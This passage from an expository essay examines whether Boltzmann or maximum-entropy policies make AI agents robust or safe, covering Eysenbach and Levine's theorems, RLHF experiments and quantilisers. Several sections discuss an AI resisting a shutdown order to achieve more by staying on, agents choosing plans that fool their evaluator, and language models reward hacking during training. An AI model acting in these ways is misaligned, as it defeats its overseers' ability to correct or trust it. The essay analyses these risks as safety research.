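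However, ½ log p does not measure how good it is to open a jar. The agent wants the cookie, and the square-root policy doesn't depend on what the cookie is worth. If the cookie is worth one unit, opening the jars has expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, and the Boltzmann rule at β = 1 also happens to open the likelier jar 60% of the time. If the cookie is worth ten units, the Boltzmann rule at the same β opens the likelier jar 98% of the time and needs 17 tries on average.

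Any policy that gives every option a nonzero probability is a Boltzmann policy if the designer defines each option's reward as the logarithm of its probability. For example, probability matching is the Boltzmann policy for a reward of log p. The exponential formula therefore adds little to the theorem. The useful result is the square root, which depends on the task's measure of success.

To see this, suppose the forgetful agent has k tries and wants the best chance of finding the cookie. For k of two or more, its odds of opening the more likely jar should be (0.7 ÷ 0.3) to the power 1/(k − 1). With two tries, this is probability matching, which finds the cookie 79% of the time. With three tries, it is the square-root policy, and with more tries the best odds approach even. With one try, the agent should always open the more likely jar, which succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 54% for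 the square-root policy.

Eysenbach and Levine also ran a simulation with five options. They converted the probabilities into rewards of ½ log p and gave the agent noisy readings of those rewards. The agent's policy converged to the one that needs the fewest tries. Because they had already done the conversion, the simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show that an agent trained on ordinary rewards would arrive at this policy.

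### An adversary who chooses the reward

Eysenbach and Levine's other theorem replaces the hidden goal with an adversary. Suppose two options are worth 2 and 1. The agent announces its probabilities, and the adversary then adds a bonus, u₁ or u₂, to each option before the agent draws. The bonuses can't be negative, and they must satisfy

exp(−u₁) + exp(−u₂) = 1.

The adversary tries to minimize what the agent earns, but it can make one option's bonus small only by making the other's large. If the agent always takes the better option, the adversary can bring that option's bonus as close to zero as it likes by putting an enormous bonus on the other, so the agent is guaranteed only 2.

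If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule at β = 1, it chooses the first option with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. The adversary's best reply is to add 0.31 to the value of the first and 1.31 to the value of the second. The agent then gets 2.31 whichever option it draws.

The proof uses the same fact as the forecasting example, where the lowest average penalty came from reporting the true probabilities. If the agent takes option i with probability πᵢ, the average bonus is lowest when exp(−uᵢ) = πᵢ, and it then equals the policy's entropy. The agent's worst-case reward is therefore its average original reward plus entropy, which is the sum that the Boltzmann rule maximises.

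An agent that faces this adversary has a good reason to follow the rule. But as Eysenbach and Levine point out, every reward the adversary can choose is at least as high as the original, so each of these problems is easier than the one the agent started with. The rule therefore protects the agent from missing out on extra reward, but not from rewards lower than the original.

They add that subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so the theorem can cover some losses too. If the constant is log 2, or about 0.69, the original rewards of 2 and 1 are among those the adversary can choose. The adversary can then lower either option's reward by up to 0.69, provided it raises the other's enough. The Boltzmann policy is the best protection against errors that follow this trade-off, but few real mistakes in a reward are likely to follow it.

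Eysenbach and Levine also prove that, for any set of possible rewards, maximum-entropy training on some reward finds a policy with the best worst case. They acknowledge that constructing this reward requires solving the hard worst-case problem first, then taking the logarithm of the solution's probabilities. They note that other measures of entropy would protect against other sets of rewards. An adversary therefore justifies the exponential formula only if the set of rewards it can choose from has the matching exponential form.

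### Obstacles that appear after training

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, extend the argument to changes in the agent's environment. They prove that maximum-entropy training can guarantee a minimum level of reward across a range of environments similar to the training environment.

For the guarantee to hold for a reward r in all these environments, the agent must train on a more pessimistic reward, which is log r divided by the number of steps, plus a bonus for actions with unpredictable results. This means r must always be positive, and calculating the bonus generally requires knowing how the environment works. Some of the agent's caution comes from the logarithm, which gives low rewards more weight and is common in methods for avoiding risk.

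In one experiment, simulated robots learned to push a puck to a goal, and the researchers then put an obstacle in the way. A robot trained with soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method, had learned many routes, and some of them still worked. One trained to maximise ordinary reward always used the same route and almost always hit the obstacle. In another task, the robots had to put a peg into a hole that the researchers moved in the least convenient direction. Both succeeded when the hole moved slightly, but only the maximum-entropy robot succeeded when it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, and neither could handle larger shifts.

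The maximum-entropy policy also did better than a deterministic policy with random noise added. In a navigation task, it acted almost deterministically near dangerous areas and more randomly where there was room. The noise got the deterministic policy past a new obstacle, but also pushed it into the dangerous areas.

In these experiments, the randomness helped after training, but the robots hadn't learned about the changes and couldn't replan. A deterministic robot keeps failing if its chosen route is blocked, like the agent that always opens the same jar. A robot that saw the obstacle could choose a clear route every time.

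The researchers also tested agents on the worst reward that the adversary could choose, and only maximum-entropy training did well. The test favours this method by construction, because the worst reward is the original reward minus the logarithm of the action's probability, and maximum-entropy training maximises the average of this reward.

Eysenbach and Levine say that maximum-entropy methods aren't necessarily the ideal way to make an agent robust. The designer still has to choose the size of the entropy bonus, and their experiments showed robustness only when the bonus was fairly large. Pitis objects more broadly that robustness, exploration and partial observability are reasons for an agent to act randomly, but they don't determine the softmax formula or the value of β.

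### One choice and several possible rewards

An agent can also be unsure of its objective when it has a good memory, makes only one choice and faces no adversary. Suppose it gives probability w₁ to one reward function, r₁, and w₂ to another, r₂, and so on. The expected reward of a policy is then

the sum over options a of πₐ × (w₁r₁(a) + w₂r₂(a) + …).

The bracket contains the option's average reward across the hypotheses. The expression is linear in the probabilities, as it was for an agent with a known objective, so the agent should take the option with the highest average. Uncertainty about the objective changes the numbers in the calculation but gives no reason to randomise.

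To take such an average, the designer must express all the reward functions in comparable units. If one reward function is in cents and another is in euros, the first will count for too much. This can be a hard problem, but the Boltzmann rule doesn't avoid it, because it needs the same averages.

Randomising can make an agent less cautious, though it is easily mistaken for caution. Suppose option A is worth 10 with probability 0.95, and −100 if the designer has misunderstood what people want, which has probability 0.05. Option B is worth 5 either way. The expected value of A is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so an agent that maximises expected value takes B. An agent that follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 takes A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38% of the time.

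| Agent | Probability of taking A | Average reward | Chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the likeliest reward function | 1 | 4.50 | 5.0% |
| Boltzmann rule on the likeliest reward function | 0.99 | 4.50 | 5.0% |
| Boltzmann rule on the average reward | 0.38 | 4.81 | 1.9% |
| Maximises the average reward | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the agent ignores the less likely hypothesis and treats A as worth 10. Adding randomness hardly changes its behaviour. Averaging over the hypotheses makes the agent careful, but randomising afterwards brings back some of the danger.

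The theorem about adversaries doesn't help much here either. To cover the case where A is worth −100 instead of 10, one would have to subtract about 110 from every reward in the adversary's set, and the Boltzmann policy's guaranteed average would then be about −100.

A designer might want more caution than averaging provides. If B were worth 4 instead of 5, an agent that maximises the average would take A and accept a 5% chance of disaster. The Boltzmann rule at β = 1 would take A 62% of the time, which reduces the chance of disaster to 3%. If the designer thinks even 3% is too much, the agent should give the loss more weight or compare the options by their worst cases, and then take B every time.

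The rule can even make an agent more reckless when there are many bad options. Suppose one option is worth 5 and a thousand others are worth nothing. At β = 1, the agent is unlikely to choose any particular worthless option, but it has an 87% chance of choosing one of them.

### Asking before acting

An agent that doesn't know what people want may be able to ask. Suppose that in the original example, where B is worth 5, a reliable answer would reveal whether A is worth 10 or −100. The agent would then take A 95% of the time and B otherwise, for an average of 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 5, or 9.75. Without asking, the best average it can get is 5, so the answer is worth up to 4.75.

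Asking is another option, and a maximising agent takes it whenever the answer adds more expected value than asking subtracts. If asking subtracts 1, the option has an expected value of 8.75. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 asks 96% of the time and chooses between A and B without the answer the other 4%.

The answer can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. If it is wrong 10% of the time under either hypothesis, the agent should take A when the person recommends it and B otherwise. The average is then 8.75 before subtracting the penalty for asking, so the answer is still worth 3.75.

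The Boltzmann rule can help the agent interpret the answer. Suppose the person knows what A is worth and picks between A and B by the rule at β = 0.44. They pick A 90% of the time if it is better by 5, and almost never if it is worse by 105. Because they rarely make the more serious mistake, their answer is worth 4.28 rather than 3.75. The agent uses the rule to predict the person's mistakes, then chooses the action with the highest expected value.

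One of Eysenbach and Levine's examples is a household robot that has to infer what its user wants. If the user is available, asking will usually take less effort than making repeated attempts. Otherwise, the robot can still remember which attempts failed. Random attempts are the best plan only if it can neither ask nor remember and has no other way to vary what it does.

### Softness as protection against a faulty reward

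An agent may also be certain about its reward but wrong. If it searches enough plans, it may find one that scores highly only because the evaluation is mistaken. This suggests that an agent that optimizes its score less strongly might be safer.

In the LessWrong post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, TurnTrout objected to agents that search every possible plan for the one with the highest evaluation, because such a search will eventually include plans that fool the evaluator. A commenter replied that an AI which gave up argmax, or maximising, would lose to an equally capable one that didn't. TurnTrout answered that searching all plans wastes effort, because the agent must then defend its judgement against its own search, and that it would do better to avoid large parts of the search.

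Another commenter proposed softmax instead. Predictions become less certain the further ahead an agent looks, so an agent that maximises estimated value tends to choose actions whose value it has overestimated. The commenter argued that handling this uncertainty correctly leads to something like softmax or soft actor-critic.

This diagnosis is right, but correcting the estimates is a better remedy than randomising. Suppose the values of plans are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and estimation errors are also normal. Plan X has an estimated value of 3 with an error variance of 9, and plan Y has an estimated value of 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Bayes' rule multiplies each estimate by 1 ÷ (1 + error variance), so the expected value is 0.3 for X and 1.6 for Y. An agent that maximises the raw estimates chooses X, and an agent that applies softmax to the raw estimates at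 β = 1 chooses X 73% of the time. An agent that maximises the corrected estimates always chooses Y.

The first commenter then asked which arguments about AI safety would fail if softmax replaced argmax. An AI with a flawed goal might ignore an order to shut down because it expected to achieve far more by staying on. Under softmax it would nearly always do the same, because the difference in value would be so large. If the difference were 20 and β were 1, the AI would obey about twice in a billion choices.

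Another commenter replied that uncertainty about the distant future makes small errors in the goal matter less. They argued that planning converges to "empowerment", which roughly means keeping many options open, whatever the goal. The first commenter still didn't see why the original argument would fail if "softmax" replaced "argmax".

This doubt seems justified, and empowerment may make the shutdown problem worse. An agent trained with an entropy bonus values situations with many available actions, as in the two-room example. If it can choose among ten actions at each of the next 100 steps, staying on is worth up to 230 in entropy bonuses at β = 1, while an agent that is off has no choices and receives no bonus.

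Boltzmann-rational choice also gives the agent little protection against a large error in its evaluation of plans. If it scores a harmful plan 20 points too high, the error multiplies that plan's odds by almost 500 million at β = 1. Lowering β reduces this effect but moves the agent towards picking uniformly from its list of plans. That may be acceptable if someone has already removed the dangerous plans, but in an unrestricted list, most plans may be useless and some harmful.

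### What the reference policy contributes

A reference policy gives the agent a better fallback than choosing uniformly at random. In preference training, the usual penalty for departing from the reference policy and an entropy bonus both lead to an exponential formula, but the entropy bonus gives every possible string of text equal weight before rewards are considered. Training with each and comparing the results can therefore indicate how much of the protection comes from the reference policy.

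Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, made this comparison with two language models, of 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, trained to summarise online posts. A reward model scored the summaries during training. After training, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's summaries with those in the dataset, and the researchers counted how often it chose the model's.

These experiments tested for reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without writing better summaries. At a learning rate that worked well with the reference penalty, the smaller model trained with an entropy bonus always over-optimised the reward, whatever the size of the bonus. At a tenth of that rate, it reached a win rate of about 50%, compared with 30–35% before this training and 50–55% in well-behaved runs with the reference penalty. But it did equally well with no entropy bonus, so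 the bonus probably wasn't responsible for the improvement.

Training the larger model with the bonus never produced a version that beat the starting model. Even a very low learning rate led to severe over-optimisation, while the reference penalty gave good results at a rate twenty times as high. In the over-optimised runs, entropy rose during training, so the models became more random while also getting better at exploiting the reward.

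The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reference, because Çağatan and Akgün divided the entropy term by the length of the answer but not the reference penalty. The penalty also needed careful tuning. One run with a reference over-optimised, though it differed from a successful run only in the size of its penalty. Still, the results suggest that the protection comes mainly from staying near sensible text, and that the exponential alone provides little.

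Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) is an apparent exception. It trains a model on recorded comparisons without a reference policy and often works well. Çağatan and Akgün show that it corresponds to maximum-entropy training with a temperature that depends on the answer's length. They suggest that it stays stable without a reference policy because the set of recorded answers is fixed and the model must favour the better answer in each comparison by a margin.

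The 2026 study that rewarded entropy only among the most plausible tokens also replaced a uniform choice with the model's own predictions of the next token. Pitis suggests a version of IIA for training with a reference, in which the relative odds of two answers depend on their difference in reward and their relative odds under the reference. This would support the exponential once a designer has chosen a reference, but it doesn't determine which reference to choose.

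Even with a good reference, the KL penalty that leads to the exponential is only one way to limit how far an agent moves from it. If the designer instead forbids the agent to make any option more than, say, 100 times as likely as under the reference, the best policy is to rank the options by estimated reward and, starting from the top, give each one 100 times its reference probability until the probabilities add up to one. In effect, the agent draws from the top 1% of what the reference would do. The researcher Jessica Taylor proposed this design, called a quantiliser, in 2016.

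If the limit keeps every option at most 100 times as likely as under the reference, the expected harm is at most 100 times as large, even if the agent's estimates of reward are completely wrong. This holds for any measure of harm that is never negative.

Suppose the reference would carry out a harmful plan once in a million choices, and a mistake gives this plan a score 20 points above all the others. An agent using the exponential formula with β = 1 carries it out 99.8% of the time. A quantiliser that draws from the top 1% carries it out once in 10,000 choices.

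A stronger KL penalty would help the exponential agent, but the KL divergence is an average and can stay small while one rare action becomes much more common. With a divergence of 1, an agent could carry out the one-in-a-million plan more than 9% of the time.

The quantiliser's guarantee is useful only if 100 times the reference's expected harm is still acceptable. The same limit applies to good plans, because the quantiliser can't distinguish a brilliant plan from one the evaluator has overrated. If the reference would choose a brilliant plan only once in a million choices, the quantiliser will choose it at most once in 10,000.
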